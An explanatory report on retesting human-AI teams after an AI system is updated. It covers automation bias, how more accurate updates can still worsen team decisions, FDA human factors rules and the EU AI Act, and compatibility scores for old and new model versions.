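# Human-AI teaming revalidation: retesting automation bias, overrides and decision time after an AI system's outputs change

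## Why an AI update can change how its users decide

Many AI systems advise people and leave the decision to them. Some estimate which hospital patients will soon be readmitted, and others score mammograms for signs of cancer, but a doctor decides what to do. Developers update such systems, usually to make them more accurate. Revalidation means testing again after an update whether the system and its users still perform safely together. Testing the AI's accuracy alone is not enough, because team performance, the quality and speed of the decisions people make with the AI, can get worse even when the AI becomes more accurate.

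*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a system that predicts, with 95% accuracy, whether a patient will return to hospital after discharge. The prediction helps her choose who gets a place on a costly support programme. After a year, she has learned that she can trust the system on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes new errors on elderly patients. She does not know about them, so she may take the wrong action for some of these patients.

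Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 patients, 200 of them elderly. The doctor accepts the AI's advice on the elderly without checking it, but checks its advice on everyone else and catches every error there. The old version makes 50 errors, all among the 800 younger patients, so she catches them all. The new version makes 20 errors, all among the elderly, so she catches none. The AI's errors have fallen from 50 to 20, but the team's have risen from zero to 20. She also still spends time checking the advice on the 800 younger patients, although the new version makes no errors on them. Real doctors miss some errors when they check, so a real case would be less stark.

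An update to a commercial product can change which cases it gets wrong. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara, which scores mammograms from 1 to 10 for risk of cancer, on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The newer version was better at distinguishing examinations with screen-detected cancer from the rest. Of those cancers, 58 rose to the top score and 11 dropped from it. Among interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, 23 rose to the top score and 24 dropped from it. The study was retrospective and no radiologist read with either version, so it doesn't show how the changes would have affected radiologists' decisions.

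### Automation bias and the terms around it

Automation bias is the tendency to let automated output replace one's own checking of the evidence. The concept comes from aviation research by Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They followed a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right.

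Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 of the same events for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted each one. Yet they did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. A tester who looked only at the total would have judged the aid a success and overlooked these errors.

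The missed events were omission errors, in which the user overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist misses a tumour that the software left unmarked. Following the wrong instructions was a commission error, as when a doctor starts a drug on the system's advice despite a conflicting laboratory result on the same screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of clinical studies, reports that both occur with current medical AI. In one of these studies, ten British breast-screening readers found a median of 71% of a set of cancers unaided, but only 39% with support from AI that had missed those cancers. The study was small and its test set contained far more AI errors than practice would, so the size of the drop may be different in practice.

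Skitka's students followed most of their aid's wrong instructions even though they underrated its accuracy, guessing that it was right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Excessive trust therefore seems not to explain their errors. An older explanation is complacency, which means monitoring automation too little because it usually works, as when a busy pilot stops checking a gauge because the alarm has always sounded in time. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, combined research on complacency and automation bias in one model based on attention. They found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. Researchers still disagree about whether the two are distinct, according to Romeo and Conti's review of 35 studies, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*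 (2025), which uses the terms interchangeably. Alberdi et al. (2009) doubted that complacency was the right diagnosis in many cases. They thought that how a person uses computer help varies with the case, the person's skill and the design of the tool.

The remaining terms describe what users do with advice and what it costs them.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Override | The user rejects or dismisses an AI output | A pharmacist closes a drug warning and dispenses the drug |
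| Compliance | The user acts when an alert appears | A nurse takes blood after a sepsis alert |
| Reliance on silence | The user takes no action because no alert has appeared | A nurse skips an examination because the screen shows no alert |
| Trust | The user's attitude that the system will help in an uncertain situation | A doctor expects the risk score to be right about elderly patients |
| Workload | The attention and effort that the task demands | A radiologist has to compare eight marked regions before lunch |
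| Decision time | The time from the appearance of the case or alert to the final decision | A radiologist records a result 40 seconds after opening the images |

Overriding an alert is a success when the alert is wrong, and complying is a success when it is right, so neither is good or bad in itself. Automation also does not necessarily lower workload. The students who had the aid found the task just as difficult as those without it.

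### The four outcomes of an alert

An alert either appears or does not, and the problem it should detect is either present or absent. That gives four outcomes. A hit is an alert with the problem present, and a false alarm is an alert without it. A miss is silence when the problem is present, and a correct silence is silence when it is absent. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that produce an alert. Specificity is the share of problem-free cases that produce none. The base rate is how common the problem is, and the positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. The last of these follows from the other three:

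positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez cites an external check on 38,455 hospital stays that found a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Those figures imply about 66 cases of sepsis in every 1,000 stays, of which the model catches 22 and misses 44. It also raises false alarms in 159 of the other 934 stays, so roughly one alert in eight is for a patient with sepsis.

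She would have a different experience on a ward with a different base rate. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value is about 2% at a base rate of 1% and about 33% at a base rate of 20%. Base rates in screening are low. The software in *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* had a specificity of 93.0%, much better than the sepsis model's, and a sensitivity of 67.1%, but only 1.5% of its alerts were correct because cancer was so rare among the women screened.

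The same arithmetic applies to an update. In the table, Transpara's top score is the alert, and screen-detected and interval cancers together are the problem it should detect. Every figure is calculated from the counts that Larsen and colleagues published.

| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 732 | 778 |
| Misses | 205 | 159 |
| False alarms | 11,231 | 11,827 |
| Correct silences | 105,541 | 104,945 |
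| Sensitivity | 78.1% | 83.0% |
| Specificity | 90.4% | 89.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 6.1% | 6.2% |

Version 2.1 finds 46 more cancers but also raises 596 more false alarms. The positive predictive value hardly changes, so a radiologist could not tell from the share of correct alerts that anything had changed. The increase of 46 is a net figure, since 81 cancers gained the top score and 35 lost it.

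### From a changed output to a changed decision

An update affects the final decision through the user, in five steps. Suppose a hospital's sepsis system alerts on more patients after an update.

1. The output changes: alerts now appear for patients with milder signs.
2. The user's experience of the system changes. A nurse who used to find sepsis behind one alert in eight finds it behind one in fifteen.
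3. Her mental model changes, that is, her belief about where the system is right and where it errs. She comes to expect that an alert is probably false.
4. Her checking changes. She glances at the chart where she once examined the patient.
5. Her decisions and decision times change. She dismisses more alerts, some correct ones among them, and gets to the others later.

In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a doctor keeps her old mental model of an AI system after its output changes. She continues to check for mistakes where the old version made them, so she can miss new errors elsewhere.

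How long such a gap lasts depends on feedback. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) divides an assisted decision into three stages: the user decides alone, revises the decision after seeing the advice, and adjusts trust after the outcome shows who was right. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, writes that team performance drops after an update and eventually recovers as users relearn the system. His evidence for the recovery is a study by Bansal and colleagues, whose participants played a game and saw the result of every choice immediately. In clinical work the result may take a month, as with readmissions, or up to two years, as with interval cancers. The relevant cases may also be too rare to learn from. The 35 cancers that lost Transpara's top score were about one in 3,400 examinations. A radiologist who read 5,000 examinations a year would see one or two such cancers,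 and most were interval cancers, which nobody had diagnosed at the time of reading. Experience alone is unlikely to correct a user's mental model under those conditions.

Users may not be looking for a change in performance after an update. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse, and other work in which they assumed by default that an update was an improvement. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites an argument that trust depends on what users expected as well as what happened. If so, a release note that promises better accuracy could affect how users react to the first few errors.

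Even a user who notices the change may not know what to do about it. Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters the same findings for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The newer output is not necessarily better for that patient. He calls this problem "update opacity", meaning that the user cannot understand how or why the update has changed the system's reasoning. A doctor who works at two hospitals can face the same conflict in a single day if the hospitals update their copies separately.

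### Why the AI's accuracy does not settle team performance

A final decision can go wrong in two ways. The user accepts a wrong output, or the user sets the output aside and then decides wrongly. The team's error rate is the sum:

team error rate = P(AI wrong and user accepts) + P(user sets the output aside and decides wrongly)

The AI's accuracy caps the first term but gives no information about the second. A more accurate version lowers the first term only if it removes errors that users had been accepting. If users had been catching those errors, the update at most saves them some work, and any new errors in cases where users trust the AI add to the first term. In Bansal and colleagues' game, an update that raised accuracy but introduced new errors lowered team scores. Developers nonetheless judged updates by the model's performance alone, according to Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners*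 (2019), an account of the same research for general readers.

In a trial that Sánchez reviews, fifty physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial had only six cases, and its confidence interval includes a gain of up to 8 points from access to GPT-4. It did not examine why physicians using GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone.

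Accuracy does carry over in other settings. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI-supported reading raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. Sánchez suggests that the difference depends on how easily users can check the output. A radiologist can inspect a marked region in seconds, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. Neither trial tested this hypothesis, but it gives a practical reason to check whether any update has made wrong outputs harder to recognise.

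### Three kinds of change

An update can change an AI system's conclusions, how it shows them, or when it shows them. New training data, a new algorithm or a new alert threshold can change the conclusions, and so can a change outside the AI. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* examined 498 British mammography systems and found that image-processing versions and settings varied. The audit did not measure the effect on any AI product, but an AI that receives differently processed images may give different scores even if it has not been updated.

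An update may change only how the AI system displays its conclusion. For example, the same risk estimate might appear as a percentage, a colour or a category, with or without an explanation. Accuracy tests on the model will give the same results as before, so only a test with users can show whether the change affects their decisions.

Timing is the least visible of the three. A doctor who sees the advice after forming an opinion can compare the two. If the advice appears together with the case, she may never make the independent decision that is the first stage in *Adjust for Trust*. Breast screening programmes can use the same score to sort examinations before anyone reads them or to support a radiologist during reading, and the person involved has a different job in each case.

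Real updates can combine several kinds of change. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a single update that added a new class of findings, retrained the probability estimates and introduced the standard reporting categories that radiologists use. A later update added the quadrant of the breast in which a finding lay. If readers had behaved differently after the first update, researchers would have had to test each change separately to know which one was responsible.

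### Who decides whether people may use the changed system

Re-authorisation is the decision by a regulator or accountable body that people may use a changed system. The Food and Drug Administration makes this decision for medical AI in the United States. In the European Union, a manufacturer needs a CE mark, and an independent certifier, called a notified body, must first assess all but the lowest-risk devices. National authorities decide in aviation and nuclear power. If no regulator has authority over an update, the hospital or company that installs it decides.

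Evidence about users can appear long after a product is authorised. Transpara 2.1 has FDA clearance and a CE mark, and clinics could use it from December 2024. Larsen and colleagues published their comparison of it with version 1.7 in January 2026, and described data on successive versions of the same mammography product as scarce.

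## When the rules require new testing with people

A manufacturer that changes a medical device may have to apply to the FDA again before selling the new version in the United States. The FDA guidance *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* covers how much evidence about users the application should contain. Human factors is the study of how people interact with technology and how its design affects them. The FDA issued the guidance on 29 May 2026 and has applied it since 1 August.

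In 2016 the FDA proposed a list of device types whose applications should include human factors data. A 2022 draft replaced the list with questions about what has changed and how much harm a user's mistake could do, and the final guidance keeps that approach. According to the Federal Register notice (2026), the guidance does not bind manufacturers or the FDA, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. Other FDA guidance covers whether a change needs a new application at all.

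### The FDA's four questions

Applications fall into three categories. In Category 1, the manufacturer gives only a conclusion and a short summary of its human factors evaluation. In Category 2, it also describes the users, the interface and any known problems, and explains why the FDA does not need to see a new test with users. In Category 3, it submits a full report that includes human factors validation testing, in which people use the finished device while testers look for errors that could cause serious harm.

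In slides with the same title as the guidance, Fiala and Maiorana (2026) of the FDA's human factors team explain how a manufacturer finds its category. The manufacturer answers up to four questions, which the FDA calls Decision Points A to D.

- A: Is this a change to an existing device? If so, the manufacturer goes to B. If the device is new, it goes straight to C.
- B: Does the change affect the user interface, the intended users, the intended uses, the places of use, the training or the labelling? If it affects none of them, the application is Category 1.
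- C: Does the change create a new critical task or affect an existing one? If not, the application is Category 2. For a new device, the question is whether it has any critical tasks at all.
- D: Given the interface's history of use, its complexity and the existing protections against error, should the FDA see a new validation test? If so, the application is Category 3. Otherwise it is Category 2.

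A critical task is one that could cause serious harm if the user does it wrongly or not at all. The FDA counts compromised medical care as harm, so a task can be critical even if the device cannot injure anyone. Examining a region that the software has marked as a possible tumour probably qualifies.

Question D is new. Under the 2022 draft, an effect on a critical task led directly to Category 3 (Lenz, 2026, *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*). A manufacturer can now argue that a written explanation is enough. According to the final text, quoted in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2026), the explanation should include objective evidence that the existing protections still work. For example, if a nurse has to confirm a dose before a pump delivers it, the manufacturer would need evidence that this step still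 catches wrong doses after the change.

The factors that favour a new test include a complex interface, a new technological feature and a type of device with known use errors. humanfactors.ca's *Decision Point D and Other Changes*, a consultancy's comparison of the draft and final text, adds recent recalls or complaints traced to use error. In FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a July public meeting about the guidance, Maiorana said that the weight of each factor depends on the device. He also declined to define a complex interface, partly because AI and adaptive algorithms keep changing what "complex" means. Lenz expects manufacturers and the FDA to disagree about some cases.

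### The use-related risk analysis

To answer question C, a manufacturer needs a use-related risk analysis, which is a table with a row for each task a user does with the device. Each row gives the possible mistakes, the situation and harm that could follow, how severe the harm would be and whether the task is critical. It also lists the protections and how the manufacturer will test that they work. The FDA expects manufacturers to update the table as they discover new risks.

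Whether a task is critical depends on how severe the harm from a mistake could be, however unlikely the mistake is. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the companion guidance on how to do human factors work, explains that this is because the probability of a use error is very difficult to determine, and many use errors can't be anticipated until someone watches people use the device.

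For a changed device in Category 3, the FDA recommends a second table that compares the old and new versions task by task. The FDA's 2022 draft guidance includes an example, and humanfactors.ca reports that the final version kept the table. The example below is one row of that table, with its columns listed vertically and filled in for an invented sepsis system that alerts at a lower risk score after an update.

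| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| User task | Examine the patient after a sepsis alert |
| Possible use error | The nurse dismisses a correct alert |
| Hazard and clinical harm | Late treatment, organ failure or death |
| Severity | Life-threatening |
| Critical task | Yes |
| Change in the task | None |
| Change in labelling or design | The manual gives the new alert threshold |
| Change in protections | None |
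| Manufacturer's comments | Alerts rise from 10 to 18 per shift, so nurses may dismiss more of them |

The greatest danger appears only in the comments column, because the other columns compare the task, the design and the protections, but not how often alerts appear or how often they are correct. A manufacturer could fill in those columns accurately and still overlook the effect on nurses.

For deciding whether a change affects a critical task, the draft recommends considering whether the change influences the user's thinking, what she sees or how she physically handles the device. Adding or removing a step may also affect a critical task. Manufacturers should analyse the whole finished device, because a change to one part can affect tasks that come before or after it. A nurse who receives almost twice as many alerts still performs the same steps, but the change may well influence how she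 thinks about each alert.

### A new screen and a better algorithm

Two of the FDA's examples lead to opposite results. The first is an implanted drug pump that a doctor programs with a separate device. The manufacturer replaces that device's monochrome screen with a small colour touchscreen tablet with new menu icons. This changes the interface, training and labelling, and it affects critical tasks. The interface is also complex and has a history of known use errors. The application is therefore Category 3, and the manufacturer has to submit a new validation study.

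If the manufacturer only enlarges the pump's drug reservoir, it has to update the labelling and software with the new volume. The drug's concentration, the dose calculation and the programming stay the same, so the change affects no critical task and the application is Category 2.

The other example is software that detects lesions in the digestive tract during an endoscopy, an examination with a camera on a flexible tube. The manufacturer improves how well the algorithm detects lesions, but the interface, users, uses, places of use, training and labelling stay the same. The answer to question B is therefore no, and the application is Category 1.

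Fiala and Maiorana's slides include a sample statement of two short paragraphs for this application. In it, the manufacturer declares that the intended users can use the device without serious use errors, that the algorithm change does not affect the interface, labelling or training, and that no further protections are necessary. The sample omits how often the software marks healthy tissue, which lesions it newly misses and how doctors respond to its marks.

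Those omissions could matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors carry out 100 examinations and that the patients have 80 lesions between them.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions marked | 68 | 76 |
| Lesions missed | 12 | 4 |
| False marks | 340 | 836 |
| Share of marks that are correct | 1 in 6 | 1 in 12 |

The new version detects 76 lesions, up from 68, and its marks look exactly as before. But doctors now have 912 marks to inspect instead of 408, and most of the additional ones are false. If doctors dismissed one in 20 correct marks with the old version but dismiss one in five with the new one, the number of lesions they find through the marks falls from about 65 to about 61. They might find some of the others without help.

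An update could also have the opposite effect, since a version with fewer false marks would give doctors less to check and might make them more attentive to each mark. Transpara's update left the share of correct alerts almost unchanged. The change in the FDA's example is therefore not necessarily harmful, but an unchanged interface is not evidence that doctors will behave as before.

A manufacturer could cite the FDA's definitions to justify a different answer to question B. The 2016 companion guidance defines the user interface as all points of interaction between user and device, including alarms and the "logic of operation" of each component. The FDA revised that guidance on 3 August 2026. According to Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, the new definition still gives alarms and device logic as examples. An algorithm that controls when a mark appears is arguably part of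 the device's logic. If so, changing the algorithm changes the interface, and the manufacturer has to go on to question C.

In at least some cases, automation bias also fits the FDA's definition of a use error. The definition covers an action, or a failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected and could cause harm. The result must also differ from what the user expected, and a device failure must not be the only cause. For example, a doctor might stop examining unmarked tissue and miss a lesion. The software's failure to mark the lesion is not the only cause, because the manufacturer expected her to look for it herself. Under the 2016 guidance, a hazard can also arise when a device does not work as its user expects, as happens to the doctor in Bansal and colleagues' example.

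The FDA evidently regards a better algorithm on an unchanged screen as the simple case, and a manufacturer that follows the Category 1 example has little reason to examine what its users do. That doesn't make the example a mistake, because it assumes that the interface has not changed, and the manufacturer has to justify that claim.

### What a manufacturer must do even if it submits nothing

The FDA responds to this criticism by saying that the categories determine what a manufacturer submits, not what it tests. In answer to a question at the July meeting, Fiala said that a Category 1 device would have to meet the same standard of validation testing as a similar device in Category 3. Federal quality rules require makers of certain devices to validate their designs and to review, approve and document changes. These rules incorporate ISO 13485, an international standard that requires manufacturers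 to include usability in their design requirements.

The FDA also recommends that manufacturers keep human factors information whether or not they submit it. In the draft, it reminded them that its investigators can generally demand to see records that the law requires. Lenz thinks inspectors may now examine this information more closely. In her experience, the FDA's reviewers expect to see the results of human factors studies, so she advises companies to have them ready even if they don't plan to submit them. The electronic application form now includes the choice of category, which she thinks makes human factors a focus of every review.

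At the same meeting, Fiala said that manufacturers should follow their own procedures to decide when to run validation tests with users. A manufacturer whose procedures require these tests only for interface changes could install a new algorithm without one. The FDA might learn of this only through an inspection or after something had gone wrong.

Rules for a particular type of device can fill some of the gap, since the human factors guidance does not override them. The rules for lesion-detection software, reproduced in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, require tests of the algorithm alone and clinical performance testing under the expected conditions of use. A clinical test could reveal a fall in team performance only if doctors used the new version. It is unclear from the Category 1 example whether the FDA would require such a test for an improved algorithm or accept one that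 the manufacturer had carried out with the old version.

### Changes that the FDA authorises in advance

Some updates skip the four questions because the FDA has agreed to them in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make to its AI. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). A change outside the plan can still require an application, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

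The previous edition of the FDA's guidance, issued in December 2024, recommended that a plan describe the planned modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and install them, and assess their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). For example, the maker of a sepsis model might plan to retrain it each year on records from more hospitals. The plan would specify which patients' records the company will test each new version on and how accurate that version must be.

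Such a plan could leave out testing with users, because the human factors categories apply to applications and an update under the plan needs no application. If the plan requires measuring only the model's accuracy, the manufacturer could retrain the model every year without showing the FDA any new evidence about nurses' decisions. But the manufacturer could protect users by including them in the plan's validation method. For example, it could commit to a test with nurses whenever a new version raises the number of alerts by more than 10% or makes new errors on patients for whom nurses usually accept the AI's advice.

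When the FDA authorises a plan, nobody knows which patients next year's model will get wrong, so the plan cannot list the new errors. A manufacturer can commit only to a method for finding these errors and a rule for responding to them, such as testing users, warning them or withholding the update.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. It requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Medical AI is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's assessment. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely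 on the system's output automatically or too much.

Awareness may not be enough to prevent automation bias. The students in Skitka's experiment knew that their aid was fallible and still followed most of its wrong instructions. A provider might try to satisfy Article 14 with a warning in the manual and a training session. The article sets no limit on how much wrong advice users may accept and prescribes no test to measure it.

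Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether a system meets the Act's requirements, when an update is a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose.

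Article 43(4) also has an exemption, similar to the FDA's change control plans, for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

The European definition could cover a better algorithm with an unchanged screen more easily than the FDA's question B does, because it depends on compliance with requirements that include accuracy and human oversight. If an update produced so many false marks that doctors could no longer check them properly, the provider would struggle to argue that oversight was still effective, even though the screen had not changed. In practice, much depends on whether the provider recognises the problem.

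These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Except for systems meant for public authorities, a system already on the market when the duties begin comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, so an update could bring an older product under the Act for the first time.

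### Five changes under both sets of rules

The table below applies the FDA's questions and the AI Act to five changes. It assumes that the first four need a new FDA application, that the European duties already apply and that the systems are high-risk. The first FDA answer follows the agency's own example. The other answers are interpretations, and a regulator could disagree.

| Change | FDA | EU AI Act | Reason to test users |
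|---|---|---|---|
| A lesion detector finds more lesions, and the screen stays the same | No change under question B: Category 1, with a short statement | New assessment only if the provider did not plan the change and it affects compliance, for example with the accuracy or oversight requirements | Doctors may dismiss correct marks if false ones become more common |
| A sepsis system alerts at a lower risk score, and the manual gives the new threshold | The labelling changes. If the extra alerts affect a critical task, question D decides between Categories 2 and 3 | New assessment if the change was unplanned and the extra alerts make effective oversight impossible | Nurses may dismiss more alerts or respond later |
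| A risk percentage becomes a green, amber or red label | The interface changes. If treatment depends on the score, Category 3 is likely unless the manufacturer has evidence that existing protections still work | New assessment if the change was unplanned and users can no longer interpret the output properly | Doctors may treat all amber patients alike, although their risks differ |
| Software that sorted mammograms before reading now marks suspicious regions during reading | The intended use and the interface change, and there is a new critical task: Category 3 is likely | The intended purpose changes, so a new assessment is necessary unless the initial one covered this use | Radiologists may search unmarked regions less carefully |
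| A manufacturer retrains a model each year under an authorised change plan | No new application and therefore no category. The manufacturer validates the update as the plan requires | No new assessment if the initial one covered the retraining | The new version may make errors in cases where users have learned to trust the AI |

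## Comparing the old and new outputs before testing people

Before testing an update with users, a developer can run the old and new versions on the same cases, for which the correct answers are known, and compare the results case by case. This comparison shows what the update changes, costs much less than a test with users, and helps the developer decide which cases that test should include.

In an invented example, a developer runs two versions of a fracture detector on 1,000 X-rays. The old version gets 800 right and the new one gets 850 right.

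| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 (new errors) |
| Old version wrong | 110 (fixed errors) | 90 |

The new version is more accurate because it fixes 110 errors and makes only 60 new ones. The two accuracy figures alone are not enough to work out these counts, because 800 right before and 850 right after could mean anywhere from zero to 150 new errors.

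### The compatibility score

The compatibility score is the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right:

compatibility score = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right = 740 / 800 = 0.925

A score of 1 means there are no new errors. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, the full version of the research behind the readmission example. They borrowed it from software engineering, where an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it.

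Research on language models usually reports the rate of new errors instead, called the negative flip rate, but papers define it in two ways. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, divide the new errors by all cases, which gives 6% for the fracture detector. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide them by the cases the old version got right, which gives 7.5%. This second rate equals one minus the compatibility score.

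The score can be compared with the new version's accuracy. If the new version's errors were unrelated to the old version's, it would get about 85% of the 800 cases right and score about 0.85. A score of 0.925 means the two versions tend to fail on the same X-rays, so much of what doctors have learned about the old version still applies.

### Where the new errors fall

The same score can have very different consequences. Suppose 200 of the X-rays show wrists and the old version got all of them right, so doctors have stopped checking its advice on wrists. They check the other 800 and catch 80% of the errors there. The 60 new errors could be spread evenly over the cases the old version got right, or they could all be on wrists.

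| | Old version | New version, errors scattered | New version, errors all on wrists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors on wrists | 0 | 15 | 60 |
| AI errors elsewhere | 200 | 135 | 90 |
| Errors that doctors accept | 40 | 42 | 78 |
| Compatibility score overall | | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Compatibility score on wrists | | 0.925 | 0.70 |

The doctors accept about as many errors as before if the errors are scattered, but almost twice as many if they are all on wrists, even though the AI makes 50 fewer errors in total.

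Bansal and colleagues distinguish two kinds of compatibility. An update is locally compatible with a user's mental model if the new version is right in every case where that user trusts the AI and the old version was right. It is globally compatible if the new version is right in every case where the old one was, which protects all users but is difficult to achieve. A developer with thousands of users cannot find out when each of them trusts the AI, but it can calculate the compatibility score separately for groups of cases that users would plausibly notice, such as images of wrists, children or patients with metal implants. A group that users can't recognise, such as images with a certain compression setting, may explain why the new version fails, but users are unlikely to have learned to trust the AI on it.

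Developers should interpret results from small groups cautiously, because a group with 30 cases and no new errors could still have a true new-error rate of almost 10%. If they examine 50 groups, a few will look bad by chance, so they should recheck any suspicious group with fresh cases. Little research helps predict how users respond to errors that cluster in particular groups. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human factors conference paper, notes that few earlier studies compared different patterns of AI error.

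### The box-sorting game

Bansal and colleagues used an online game to test how new errors affect people. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to decide whether boxes were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each box. The worker could accept it or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents.

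The correct answers were random, so workers couldn't get better at judging the boxes themselves. They could learn only which kinds of boxes Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worwho always accepted its advice would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, workers had to learn when to reject it.

Each game had 150 rounds. At round 75, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%, in one of three ways:

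- Same error boundary: Marvin still failed on the same kind of box, but was more accurate overall.
- Compatible: the errors shrank to part of the old group, for example from all blue squares to small blue squares, so there were no new errors.
- Incompatible: Marvin began to fail on boxes that it had previously got right.

Workers with the incompatible update scored lower than workers whose Marvin was not updated and stayed at 80%. The compatible update raised scores.

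The payments made new errors very expensive. A worker who always knew when Marvin was right would earn an average of 3.2 cents per box before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 boxes, the update would earn that worker an extra 15 cents, less than the cost of accepting one wrong recommendation. The researchers chose these payments to imitate high-stakes work, but the same update might have helped in a job where mistakes cost less.

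The game could make the problem look smaller than it would be in medicine, because workers got immediate feedback and could relearn Marvin's errors much faster than a doctor could. It could also make the problem look larger, because workers lacked the expertise that might help a doctor spot a bad recommendation. We therefore can't use the game's results to predict how much a particular hospital would lose from an incompatible update.

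### Retraining for compatibility

Ordinary training does not reliably produce compatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, using 200 examples for the old version and 5,000 for the new one. The new versions all predicted better, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new version was wrong in 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. Most real updates involve a smaller change than this, so their scores may be higher.

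The researchers' remedy is to penalise new errors during training. Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. They added a second term:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × ordinary loss on cases the old version got right

The developer chooses λ. When λ is 0, training is the same as usual. When λ is 1, a mistake on a case the old version got right counts twice as much as any other mistake.

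As the researchers raised λ, the first improvements in compatibility reduced predictive performance only slightly, but further improvements reduced it more. The developer of the fracture detector might accept reading five fewer X-rays correctly out of 850 to halve the number of new errors, but not 50 fewer. The researchers also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's outputs, but the new version then learns the old one's mistakes too.

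The penalty protects every case the old version got right, whether or not users trusted the AI on it. A developer that knew doctors never checked the AI's answers on wrists could set a larger penalty for new errors there, which might prevent the most dangerous ones with less loss of accuracy.

Echterhoff and colleagues developed a similar method for language models, in which they train a small add-on for the new model. Training pulls the add-on towards the new model's output where the add-on's prediction is correct, and towards the old model's output where it is wrong. This reduced new errors by up to 40%, for example in an update from Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2.

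A developer can also keep the old version and send it the cases the new one seems most likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of cases in three updates. Accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points in one, did not change in another and fell by 0.3 points in the third, because the old version also got some cases wrong that the new one would have got right. They chose how to select the cases after seeing the results, so a developer might do worse in practice.

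All of these methods require access to the models. A hospital that buys a finished product can only compare the versions and decide whether to install the new one.

### New errors in language models

Recent language models also make new errors when they improve. Sheng and Lu compared successive versions of open models on question answering, mathematics and programming. The table shows their results for the update from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, with compatibility scores calculated from their counts.

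| Test | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Right before | Of these, now wrong | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam questions) | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 | 0.71 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 | 0.97 |
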